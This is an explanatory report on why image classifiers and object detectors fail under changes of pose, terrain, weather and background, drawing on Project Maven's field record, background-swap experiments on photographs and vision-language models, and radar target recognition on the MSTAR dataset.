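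The researchers then placed each object at random angles and distances against a plain background. For the median object, the classifier got 3.09% of the pictures right. Turning an object by only eight to ten degrees sometimes changed a correct label to a wrong one. Anh Nguyen, one of the researchers, told Gizmodo that the classifier labeled a slightly rotated fire truck a school bus "with almost near-certain confidence".

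The 3% figure partly reflects object size, because many of the random positions put the object far from the camera and most of the correct answers came from close-ups. Most of the wrong labels also had low confidence, typically 0.21 compared with 0.41 for correct labels, so the fire truck was not a typical case.

Alcorn and colleagues also tried adding pictures of the 30 objects in troublesome poses to the training data, but the retrained network did not do well on different objects from the same classes. For example, training on pictures of one fire truck from below did not help it recognize other fire trucks from that angle.

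Later networks did better. Ollikka and colleagues showed people and software pictures of rotated 3D models of 51 objects and asked them to choose between two labels for each picture, so guessing would score 50%.

| Viewer | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
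| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

The test was somewhat biased against the networks, because the researchers chose nearly half of the rotated pictures because another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified them. On the remaining rotated pictures, the five networks averaged 80.0%, still well below people. Gemini came close to human accuracy, but the researchers could not say whether it reasoned differently about the pictures or had trained on different data.

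Ollikka and colleagues also cite earlier work that distinguishes rotation within the picture from rotation in depth, which shows a different side of the object. Engineers can easily rotate training pictures, and networks trained on the rotated pictures cope well with objects turned within the picture but still struggle with objects turned in depth. For a drone looking straight down, engineers can therefore supply pictures of tanks pointing in every direction, but they can't make an overhead view by rotating a side view.

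All of these models are now old. In a small test in *VISTA* (2026), GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, found the front of household appliances and their parts in 93% of 68 cases, compared with 56% for GPT-4o. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) reports the first models to match people on an established test of 3D shape. These models were trained on several views of each scene.

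*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) found that nine open models could tell whether an object had rotated in 84.2% of cases, but judged the size of the rotation correctly in only 37% to 39%, compared with 33% for guessing. Commercial models scored higher but had the same weakness.

None of these tests used military vehicles. In *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a review from Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) note that even large general models lose accuracy on unfamiliar data, especially in specialised fields. The strongest models of 2026 probably recognise an upside-down bus much better than the classifiers of 2018 did, but it is less clear how well they would tell one armoured vehicle from another at an odd angle.

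### Terrain, weather and damage: Maven's record

Several of these gaps affected Project Maven in the field, although its earliest accuracy figure was encouraging. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reports that the software identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began in late 2017.

*Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, gives a later and much less flattering account of the same period. In a review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) writes that special operators in Somalia found the first software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.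 The Economist adds in its review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), that the software labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia and, a year later, trees as people in Afghanistan.

These accounts may not contradict each other, because "accuracy" can mean different things. Suppose a drone films 100 vehicles. The software finds 80 of them, and also draws 100 boxes around rocks and trees:

share of vehicles found = 80/100 = 80%

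share of detections that are wrong = 100/180 = 56%

An official could truthfully report 80% while an operator saw mostly false alarms. Neither account explains how the Pentagon did the counting.

The most widely repeated figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to a summary of it in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The summary adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that Maven's success rate fell in other places. Air Force Times, citing the same report, writes that the rate dropped below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

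According to Manson's book, models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that the objects were different there too. The 40-point drop therefore reflects both new backgrounds and new objects, and nobody has published how much each contributed.

The war in Ukraine exposed more gaps in 2022. The software had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks, and it could not pick out tanks with their turrets blown off, which made it useless for assessing battle damage. "Tank" is arguably the right label for a burnt-out tank, but a commander choosing what to strike needs to know that it is already destroyed. If the training data has no label for wrecks, getting better at recognizing tanks will not enable the software to make that distinction.

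Detection scores in Ukraine fell to between 10% and 30%, Manson said, and began to recover after the Maven team collected new satellite images and had its suppliers retrain the software. The new images included the long line of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, according to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). These images did not exist until the invasion had begun. According to The Economist's review, the team tried more than 1,500 algorithms in 2021 and 2022 and kept about two dozen for Ukraine.

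Here are the figures in the order of the events they describe, as far as the sources date them:

| Reported result | Place or condition | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 80% accurate | First combat trials | Late 2017 | Trajectory, citing Defense One |
| More than half of detections wrong | Somalia | From late 2017 | Kraus, on Manson's book |
| 70%, falling to 30% | Afghanistan, then the Philippines | Before Ukraine | *Point, click, destroy*, on Manson's book |
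| 10% to 30% before retraining | Ukraine | 2022 | Manson in The Wire China |
| 60%, against 84% for analysts | Tests with an Army corps | Published in 2024 | Bloomberg, via *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |
| Below 30% | Bad weather or poor visibility | Published in 2024 | Bloomberg, via Air Force Times |

The rows do not form a trend, because the tasks, places and probably the measures differ. They are also not fully independent. Manson covered Maven for Bloomberg before writing the book, so much of the public record may come from one reporter's sources. Manson said the Pentagon also lacked a human baseline in the early years, which made it hard to tell whether a score was good or bad.

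All of these figures are at least two years old, and no comparable ones seem to have been published since. Use of Maven has continued to grow, and in October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The more recent evidence is mostly descriptive. Manson said in 2026 that software for recognising Chinese ships had correctly identified a destroyer in a demonstration, but that its accuracy was still lower than anyone would want, despite an enormous effort to collect data. On boats with a single camera, one drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking.

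Camouflage also causes missed targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. The training data may lack images of vehicles partly covered by nets or branches.

### Objects nobody labelled

The lack of a suitable label matters most when the law protects the object in the picture.

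The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark medical staff, vehicles and buildings that armed forces may not attack. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that these emblems, and the logos of aid organisations, appear to be absent from military training sets or treated as background noise. Outsiders can't inspect the data to confirm this, and Maven has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years, according to Kraus. The Just Security article also says that the Pentagon has no specific requirement for targeting software to recognise aid workers, and that its test procedures do not check for the emblems.

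If the article is right, training on mislabelled ambulances could do more harm than leaving ambulances out. Suppose a collection contains 200 ambulances, all labelled as trucks. Training then rewards the classifier for ignoring the red cross, or even for treating it as a sign of a truck. The test set uses the same labels, so every ambulance classified as a truck counts as correct.

Aid convoys are also easy to confuse with military ones. Just Security notes that aid workers often travel in armoured vehicles, store supplies in guarded compounds and use a lot of radio equipment. It calls for a pass-or-fail test before deployment, in which the software must not recommend a strike when an emblem is present. Engineers could build such a test fairly easily for the three legal emblems, but the many logos of aid groups would be harder to cover. A camera that records only heat may not show a painted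 emblem.

The usual example of a misclassified person is a child playing with a stick. Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* describes a hypothetical case in which software labels the child as an adult carrying a gun, and asks how many children with sticks, possibly none, were in the training data. The mechanism is the same as for the overhead tank. If the only people holding long thin objects in the training data were armed adults, the classifier learns to treat a stick as evidence for "armed adult". Adding a few hundred pictures of children with sticks, farmers with tools and men carrying pipes would push it to rely on other features.

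### Why military pictures are scarce

An army cannot easily photograph another country's missile launchers, especially from every angle and in every season, whereas a developer of driverless cars can fill gaps in its data by sending out more cars with cameras. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) write in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* that armed forces restrict access to their operational images for secrecy and that public sources offer little variety. For their study of 15 types of military vehicle, they could gather only 959 pictures from the web. Radar researchers have relied heavily on a single, limited American collection called MSTAR.

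Even large archives may be of little use for training. When Maven started, its team had access to several years of drone video, but the recordings were stored in cupboards and were incompatible with the new systems. The hard drives on Navy submarine-hunting aircraft were erased after every mission. Labels were also unreliable. Maven first used volunteers from the armed services, who labeled inconsistently and sometimes got so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images.

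The number of possible conditions makes all this worse, because they multiply. Take 15 types of vehicle, eight directions, four camera heights, five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three states of repair:

15 × 8 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 28,800 combinations

*Point, click, destroy* estimates that training a single algorithm takes perhaps 10,000 labelled images. Even if each image showed a different combination, about two-thirds of the combinations would have no image. A network does not need a picture of every combination, since what it learns about snow from one vehicle may help with another. But *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) suggests that each change adds its own source of error, so networks should be especially fragile when several changes occur together. Real collections also cover the combinations far less evenly, because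 photographers return to the same ranges and drones fly over the same roads.

### What synthetic images add

Engineers can fill some gaps with synthetic (computer-generated) images. One method places a detailed 3D model of a vehicle in an artificial scene, where the engineer chooses the angle, distance and lighting. A newer method uses a diffusion model, the type of program behind most AI picture generators, to produce images from written descriptions.

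Fokkinga and colleagues tested diffusion images on their 15 vehicle types, which included the Leopard tank and the BTR-80 troop carrier. General picture generators know little about such vehicles, so the researchers first adjusted one for each type, using either eight or 24 real photographs. They then generated 150 pictures per type and used them, together with the real ones, to train a detector. They measured its performance on 449 other real photographs by mean average precision, a score that rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false alarms. A detection counted only if its box matched the true one closely enough:

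area shared by both boxes / area covered by either box ≥ 0.5

The generated pictures raised the score by up to 8.0 points when there were eight real photographs per type. The written descriptions gave only loose control over the vehicle's angle and pose, so the researchers also guided the generator with outlines taken from 3D models. The outlines raised the score by a further 4.1 points with eight real photographs, but gave no extra benefit with more.

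The experiment shows that synthetic images help when real ones are few, a useful gain for almost no extra photography. But the test photographs came from the same web search as the training photographs, so the result does not show whether synthetic images would have prevented a collapse like the one in the Philippines.

An image generator is also limited by the images it is given. If all eight photographs of a vehicle show its front, the generator will make up the back, and the detector will learn the made-up version. A 3D model solves this problem only if someone knows the vehicle well enough to build one. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) cites two studies in which classifiers trained on generated images did worse than classifiers trained on real ones. In one of them, the real images were suitable photographs selected from the generator's own training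 data.

Synthetic images create their own distribution shift because they differ from real photographs in ways a person may not notice. Hofmeijer and colleagues call this the synthetic-to-real gap and consider it a particularly difficult kind of shift, but they still see good reasons to use synthetic images. In an earlier study they cite, adding a large set of simulated military vehicles to a few real pictures improved detection, and more variety among the simulated vehicles improved it further. Engineers can also use synthetic images for testing, by changing only the weather or only the angle to see which causes errors. Such a test could have separated the effects of the three changes in the Air Force's missile trial.

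### Failures that are certain but unpredictable

Synthetic images can fill only the gaps that someone has thought of. In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2021) argues that some gaps will always remain. Autonomous systems need data that match the data their developers built and tested them on, and conditions in war are too harsh, changeable and hostile for anyone to guarantee this. Holland Michel concludes that these systems will suffer failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate".

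That can sound like a contradiction, but a simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose there are 1,000 unusual situations that a classifier might meet, such as a tank carrying a mattress or a bus with its roof torn off, and each turns up in one image out of 100,000. Together they account for 1% of all images. An engineer collects 10,000 training images at random. The chance that any particular situation is missing from them is

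(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 90%

so about 900 of the 1,000 situations do not appear in the training data at all. If drones then send back 100,000 images a day, roughly 900 of those images will show something the classifier has never seen. The engineer can predict that number quite well without being able to name the situations. Ten times as many training images would still leave out about 370 of them.

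Holland Michel's argument is strongest for oddities of this kind and for anything an enemy does on purpose to look unfamiliar. It applies less well to Maven's worst results, because planners could have foreseen green terrain in the Philippines and February snow in Ukraine, and tested the software for both before sending it there.

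## How a change of background changes the label

Maven's accuracy dropped in the Philippines because both the terrain and the objects were new. A background swap can separate these two effects. The researcher keeps the object's pixels, replaces the rest of the picture, and counts how often the label changes.

### Keeping the object and replacing the rest

A person or a program traces the outline of an object, such as a tank, in a photograph. The researcher pastes the tank onto a second photograph, whose own object has been removed, and gives the classifier both the original picture and the new one. The tank's pixels are the same in both, so the tank cannot be why the labels differ.

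A test in a new place is less precise because the light, camera, distance and model of tank may all differ from the training data, along with the ground. Low accuracy there shows that some difference matters but does not identify which one.

One useful measure is the background gap:

background gap = accuracy with backgrounds from the object's own class − accuracy with backgrounds from random classes

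The two-reading classifier described earlier calls every vehicle on sand a tank and every vehicle on asphalt a bus. It is 100% accurate when each vehicle has its usual background and 50% accurate when the background is random, so its gap is 50 points. A classifier that used only the shape reading would be 90% accurate in both cases, so its gap would be zero. The gap therefore measures how much a classifier relies on the background, separately from how hard the objects are to recognise.

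Cutting and pasting can also change a label for reasons unrelated to the background's content. The cut may leave a rough edge or a thin rim of the old background, and the shadows may fall the wrong way. Removing an object leaves a hole that reveals the object's size. Software that fills such holes with invented detail could make this worse, since it may have learned to put an insect in a gap on a flower. Most of these effects cancel out only if both pictures being compared are pasted, as they are in the background gap.

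The method also works for object detectors. *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling* (2025) describes a version that pastes objects from street scenes onto random backgrounds and counts how many the detector still finds. This tests, for example, whether the detector can find a car when there is no road.

### The 2020 experiment on photographs

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known set of background swaps in *Noise or Signal*. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 5,045 training pictures and 450 test pictures in each. A program traced the outlines of objects to separate them from their backgrounds, and the researchers removed bad cuts from the test set by hand. They then made seven altered versions of the pictures.

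The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks. Both were trained on unaltered photographs, the second on about four times as many as the first. Random guessing would score 11%.

| Test pictures | Trained on the basic set | Trained on four times as many pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 86.0% | 96.3% |
| Object on another background from its own class | 73.8% | 89.9% |
| Object on black | 63.2% | 84.1% |
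| Object on a background from a random class | 53.6% | 75.6% |
| Object on a background from one particular wrong class | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Background with a black hole in the shape of the object | 42.2% | 55.8% |
| Background only, with the object's box filled by more background | 40.5% | 43.6% |
| Background only, with a black box over the object | 32.9% | 34.0% |

The background gap is 20.2 points for the first network and 14.3 for the second. The first network also scored 12 points lower on objects pasted onto own-class backgrounds than on the original photographs. Some of that loss probably comes from the pasting, and some may come from the breadth of the classes. "Bird" includes both seabirds and forest birds, so a gull pasted into a wood still counts as having an own-class background.

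Both networks also identified the class of a removed object from the background alone far more often than chance. The size of the removed box explains only a little of this. A network trained only on objects on black backgrounds scored about 23% on the background-only pictures, presumably because it had learned which classes tend to be large.

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the background most likely to mislead the network about each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network give the background's class instead of the object's. The most effective insect background made it label 52% of the non-insect objects "insect".

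The 87.5% is easy to misread as an error rate. It counts an object if any one of many backgrounds succeeds, and such a figure can be high even when each background seldom does. If an object met 200 backgrounds and each had an independent 1% chance of changing its label, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

An enemy who can choose where to park has reason to care about the worst case, but the gap is a better guide to a classifier's performance when backgrounds occur by chance.

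Another widely repeated result is that the network needed the background to classify 35% of the pictures correctly: it labeled the originals correctly but failed once the objects were pasted onto random backgrounds. The true share is probably lower, because the comparison was with untouched originals and so the 35% includes errors caused by the pasting itself. Only about 3% of the original photographs had a background that made the network mislabel an object it would otherwise have labeled correctly. An ordinary test hardly reveals the problem because most photographs show objects where people expect them.

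These networks are now several generations old. The experiment remains the clearest demonstration of the effect, but its percentages do not describe current models.

### Familiar and unfamiliar places

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona had already used camera traps to test how a change of background affects recognition in real places. A camera trap is a fixed camera triggered by an animal's movement or heat, so its background hardly changes from one picture to the next, and no photographer chooses the shot.

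"Recognition in Terra Incognita" used 57,868 pictures of 15 kinds of animal, taken at 20 locations in the American Southwest. The researchers trained a network on pictures from ten of the locations, then tested it on pictures taken there on other days and on pictures from nine new locations. The region and the kinds of animal were the same throughout.

| Input to the classifier | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
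|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping more than halved the error at both familiar and new locations, but the error was still more than twice as high at the new ones. A tight box around an object therefore does not solve the problem, either because the box still contains some background or because the animal itself looks different in new locations.

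The network could have used the background as a shortcut, because each location had its own mix of species. If one camera mostly photographs opossums, the rocks and bushes in its view predict "opossum". However, the locations also differed in lighting, viewing angle and camera type, with some cameras using infrared and others a white flash. The study measured the total drop in performance at new locations, so its results can't show how much of that drop came from the background.

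Finding the animals was easier than identifying them. The detectors' average precision on single pictures fell from about 77% at familiar locations to about 71% at new ones. For target recognition, this suggests that a detector could keep drawing boxes in roughly the right places while its labels became much less reliable, and an operator might not notice.

*WildIng* (2026) combines these pictures with camera-trap pictures from the African savanna to test how well a model transfers between regions.

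### Models trained on pictures and captions

The networks in those studies learned from pictures labeled from fixed lists. Models such as CLIP instead learn from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a short description for each possible label, such as "a photo of a vulture", and chooses the closest match. CLIP did well on many older tests of distribution shift, and some researchers hoped that such varied training data had largely removed the background problem.

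Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, tested how backgrounds affect CLIP models using CounterAnimal, a collection of about 13,000 wildlife photographs of 45 kinds of animal. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and compared the models' accuracy on each kind of animal in a common setting and a less common one. One CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

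The researchers used that model to build the test. They kept only animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds, and chose the backgrounds where it did best and worst. The model's average drop of 30 points is therefore partly a product of the selection. The other CLIP models are better evidence, and they all lost between 9 and 24 points of accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also proved, for a simplified version of CLIP, that training links the caption to the background if the two appear together often enough. In an experiment with coloured backgrounds, captions that named both the object and the background ("a photo of X in a Y background") gave no useful protection against this.

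CounterAnimal uses photographs of different individual animals instead of placing the same animal on different backgrounds, so a vulture in a tree may also be smaller than one in flight, half hidden or in a different posture. *Concept Regions Matter* raises this problem and tries to measure it. The method hides groups of image patches from CLIP, records how much hiding each group lowers the score for the chosen label, and checks whether the important patches lie on the animal or around it.

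By this measure, the background was responsible for 6.2% of errors in common settings and 7.3% in uncommon ones. The error rates were 32.1% and 46.6%. Multiplying these figures gives background-driven errors in about 2.0% and 3.4% of the pictures, a difference that would explain only about 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points between the two error rates. Most errors were confusions between similar species, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

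This estimate may be too low. Suppose CLIP's scores depend mainly on the animal and are almost equal for jaguar and cheetah. A small contribution from the grass can then determine the label, but the method will attribute the error to the animal because the animal contributed most of the score.

The same paper then tested actual swaps, using an AI image editor to place objects from 33 classes, including airships and locomotives, on 20 kinds of background. The accuracy of one standard CLIP model fell by an average of 23.8 points compared with the original photographs. The drop ranged from almost nothing for a few classes to more than 50 points for a few others, so the average may not reflect the result for the class that matters most to a user. The experiment had no control like the own-class backgrounds in *Noise or Signal*, so some of the drop may come from the editing.

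In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues cut objects out of their backgrounds before classifying them. This raised accuracy on five datasets with misleading backgrounds, including CounterAnimal, in some cases to 100%. The gain depends on first picking out the right object, which the researchers describe as the remaining difficulty.

### Objects that are not there

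Multimodal language models give text answers to questions about pictures. They may miss an object because it is in an unusual place, or report an absent object because the picture shows its usual surroundings.

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) measured both in *SpurLens*. For each kind of object, a language model listed things that often appear with it, such as a road with a fire hydrant. A detector then ranked real photographs by how clearly they contained each cue. The researchers asked the models being tested whether the object was in the photographs at the top and bottom of the ranking. The table shows how often each model answered yes for everyday photographs from the COCO collection.

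| Model | Object present, cue present | Object present, cue absent | Object absent, cue present | Object absent, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

On this test, Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, rarely reported objects that weren't there, but it did so over 20 times as often when the usual cue was present. The equivalent military error would be reporting a tank in an empty firing position.

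For each model and object, the researchers reported the cue with the largest effect, so the figures show strong cases rather than typical ones. For the same reason, Hosseini and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank models. The photographs also differ in more than the cue, since a fire hydrant in a warehouse may itself look unusual.

Another of their experiments avoids that problem by deleting the image patches that contained the object. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of COCO pictures with the usual cue and 15.1% of those without it. Both rates may be so high because deleting patches produces strange pictures, but the difference between them again suggests that the surroundings influence the answer. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the output of a vision component alone and found a gap about as large as Qwen2-VL's, so the language half of these models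 is not the only source of the error.

Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, kept the picture the same and changed the question. For example, one question asked whether a photograph of a baseball field contained a baseball bat, and another asked whether it contained a vehicle. The photograph showed both, but the vehicle was less expected. In a pilot with 50 pairs of questions, changing the question lowered GPT-5's score from 100 to about 61 out of 100, on a measure that counts both missed objects and false reports.

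In the full test of 2,000 questions, GPT-5 missed 29% of the unexpected objects and reported 11% of the expected objects that were absent. It missed a prominent train in a picture of an office and reported a ball on a sports field that had none. Qwen3-VL, a widely used open model, did about as well overall.

Poor visibility could explain the drop in the pilot. Li and colleagues reject that explanation because the pictures had not changed, but a vehicle parked beyond a baseball field may be much smaller than the bat. Their comparison by size is more convincing, because unexpected objects were harder to find at every size. GPT-5 found 94% of large objects in a standard test and 84% in theirs. For small objects, it found 78% and 68%.

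There seems to be no published comparable test of the strongest models released later in 2026. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (August 2026) still describes reliance on backgrounds as an unsolved problem, but it does so to motivate its research, not to report a new measurement.

### Larger models and more data

Larger models usually lose less accuracy when the background changes. Among CLIP models trained on the same two billion captioned pictures, the drop on CounterAnimal was 20.0 points for the smallest of five designs and 10.6 for the largest. *From What to How* (2025) also finds that larger CLIP models are better at telling real members of a class from pictures that contain only a misleading cue. Similarly, *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) found that more accurate ImageNet classifiers were generally less vulnerable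 to such cues.

More accurate models can still use backgrounds, and may even use them better. In *Noise or Signal*, the strongest of five pretrained networks had learned more about backgrounds than the weakest, and still more about objects. It classified 20.6% of background-only pictures correctly, compared with 15.7% for the weakest, but its background gap was smaller, at 7.8 points against 13.6.

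The evidence on the amount of data is less encouraging. These are the drops on CounterAnimal for two sizes of CLIP model:

| Training pictures | Smaller model (ViT-B/16) | Larger model (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION, 400 million | 20.9 points | 17.6 points |
| LAION, 2 billion | 20.0 points | 16.0 points |
| DataComp, 1 billion, strictly filtered | 16.1 points | 9.4 points |
| DFN, 2 billion, strictly filtered | 14.4 points | 10.2 points |

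Training on five times as many pictures from the same kind of source reduced the drop by only one or two points, while filtering the pictures for quality reduced it much more. But the test may be especially hard for models trained on LAION, because the model used to select the test photographs was also trained on LAION. Filtering made less difference in the background swaps in *Concept Regions Matter*. For the larger model, the background caused 15.7% of errors after training on either filtered collection and 16.9% after training on LAION.

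Older results also suggest that adding more training pictures does little by itself. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested a CLIP model trained on 400 million captioned pictures on Waterbirds, the collection of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. The model recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land, and was more sensitive to the background than a different model trained on 12 million pictures. Beery and colleagues compared training on a quarter, half and all of the camera-trap pictures from their ten training locations. Accuracy on cropped animals at new locations was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4% respectively.

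*Noise or Signal* reports conflicting results on whether more training data narrows the gap. The gap fell from 20.2 to 14.3 points with four times as many images, but it barely changed in a separate experiment that varied the amount of data sixteenfold. A ResNet-50 pre-trained on all of ImageNet had a gap of only 6.0 points, and the researchers could not explain why. Training with more detailed labels, such as many kinds of dog instead of one class, accounted for about two points at most.

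Training on pictures that break the link between object and background has a much clearer effect. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network only on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, the gap in accuracy between own-class backgrounds (71.3%) and random ones (71.5%) disappeared. However, the network was less accurate on ordinary photographs, at 73.2% instead of 86.0%. Li and colleagues further trained Qwen3-VL on just 600 questions about unexpected or missing objects, and its score on their test rose from 79.6 to 82.8.

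This fits the earlier explanation of why more pictures from the same ranges do not help. Even a modest number of pictures of tanks on asphalt and buses on sand would help more, because the background would then predict the label less reliably.

### Vehicles seen from above

A vehicle can take up very little of a satellite photograph. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, a tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide measures about 23 by 12 pixels, or roughly 270 pixels in all. That is about 0.5% of a frame of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks.

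Cropping helps, but less than one might think. If the tank is parked diagonally, an upright box around it measures (7 + 3.5)/√2 = 7.4 metres on each side, and the tank fills only

(7 × 3.5) / 7.4² ≈ 44%

of the box. The rest is ground.

There appear to be no published background-swap experiments on aerial or satellite photographs of vehicles, although the literature is large and one may exist. The size of the effect in these images is therefore unknown. Maven's loss of accuracy in new terrain is consistent with such an effect, but other factors may also have contributed.

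The closest evidence comes from shrinking objects in ordinary photographs. *Concept Regions Matter* tested 18 models on seven changes, and for all of them the two most damaging were making the object smaller and changing the viewpoint. With smaller objects, the best model's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 39.3%, and the share of its errors caused by the background rose from 15.9% to 30.4%. Changing the viewpoint lowered its accuracy slightly more, to 36.7%, but hardly raised that share. This suggests that small objects in particular make a model rely more on the background, as one would expect, since they supply less information.

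Many current models first cut the image into square patches, and the size of those patches may also matter. When objects were shrunk, the background caused 50.7% of errors in a CLIP model with patches 32 pixels wide and 30.5% in a similar model with patches 16 pixels wide. The tank in the satellite photograph could fit inside one of the larger patches, which would then be nearly three-quarters ground. Engineers can enlarge the crop before classifying it, but that adds no detail.

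These tests used everyday objects photographed mostly from the ground, and models not specially trained on overhead pictures. A detector trained on many thousands of vehicles seen from above might rely much less on the background, or more if all its pictures came from a few bases. Engineers could test this by pasting the same vehicles onto sand, grass, snow and asphalt, using backgrounds from other pictures of the same vehicle class as a control. For radar images, *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reports a direct test of background reliance that blanks out either the vehicle or its surroundings.

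## Radar images: vehicles recognised by the ground around them

Radar researchers have known since 2004 that a classifier can recognise military vehicles by the ground they stand on. The evidence for this is better than it is for aerial photographs, largely because most radar researchers test their methods on the same public dataset, MSTAR.

### How to read a radar image

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images from radio echoes. An aircraft or satellite sends out pulses and records the echoes as it moves. A computer combines the echoes as if one very long antenna had received them, which gives much finer detail than the real antenna could. SAR works at night and in almost any weather.

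Each pixel records how strongly a patch of ground reflected the pulses back to the radar. Metal corners and flat plates reflect most strongly, so a vehicle looks like a cluster of bright dots. The vehicle also blocks the pulses, leaving a dark radar shadow on the side away from the radar. The rest of the image is clutter, the grainy return from grass, soil or trees.

The length of the shadow depends on the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar looks down:

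shadow length = vehicle height / tan(depression angle)

A vehicle 2.5 metres tall casts a shadow 9.3 metres long at 15 degrees, 8.2 metres at 17 degrees and 2.5 metres at 45 degrees. A small change of angle therefore alters the image only slightly, but a large one can make the same vehicle look quite different.

### The MSTAR collection

The US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory produced MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) in the 1990s. It covers ten types of vehicle: two tanks (T-62 and T-72), four armoured troop carriers and scout vehicles (BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70), an artillery vehicle (2S1), an anti-aircraft gun (ZSU-23-4), a truck (ZIL-131) and a bulldozer (D7). The radar viewed them from all sides, mostly at depression angles of 15 and 17 degrees. Only a few types have public images at 30 or 45 degrees.

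More than half of the studies in the field still rely on MSTAR, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a newer dataset. In the standard test, researchers train a network on images taken at 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks get about 99% of them right.

Little changes between the two sets, although this split looks stricter than a random one. Both usually contain the same individual vehicle for each type. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, add that the images of each type often share one background. MSTAR includes three grassland sites, but most of the public images come from one of them. Even within one field, the height, density and water content of the grass affect the echo, so patches that look alike to a person can differ on radar.

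A network that has learned to link one patch of grass with the BTR-70 will pass the test, because the BTR-70 stands on similar grass in the test images. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, a survey of methods tested on MSTAR, call this one of the collection's major flaws. The public records do not explain exactly how the link between vehicle and ground arose.

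### Removing the vehicle

In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (2020), Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network on whole MSTAR images and then blacked out parts of the test images. The table shows the share of images the network labelled correctly for five of the ten vehicle types and for all ten together.

| Vehicle | Whole image | Target hidden | Clutter hidden | Target only | Clutter only |
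|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRDM-2 | 99% | 88% | 9% | 3% | 37% |
| ZIL-131 | 97% | 97% | 34% | 36% | 97% |
| BTR-70 | 100% | 29% | 5% | 6% | 70% |
| T-72 | 97% | 0% | 17% | 16% | 0% |
| ZSU-23-4 | 99% | 4% | 99% | 99% | 4% |
| All ten types | 98% | 27% | 33% | 34% | 23% |

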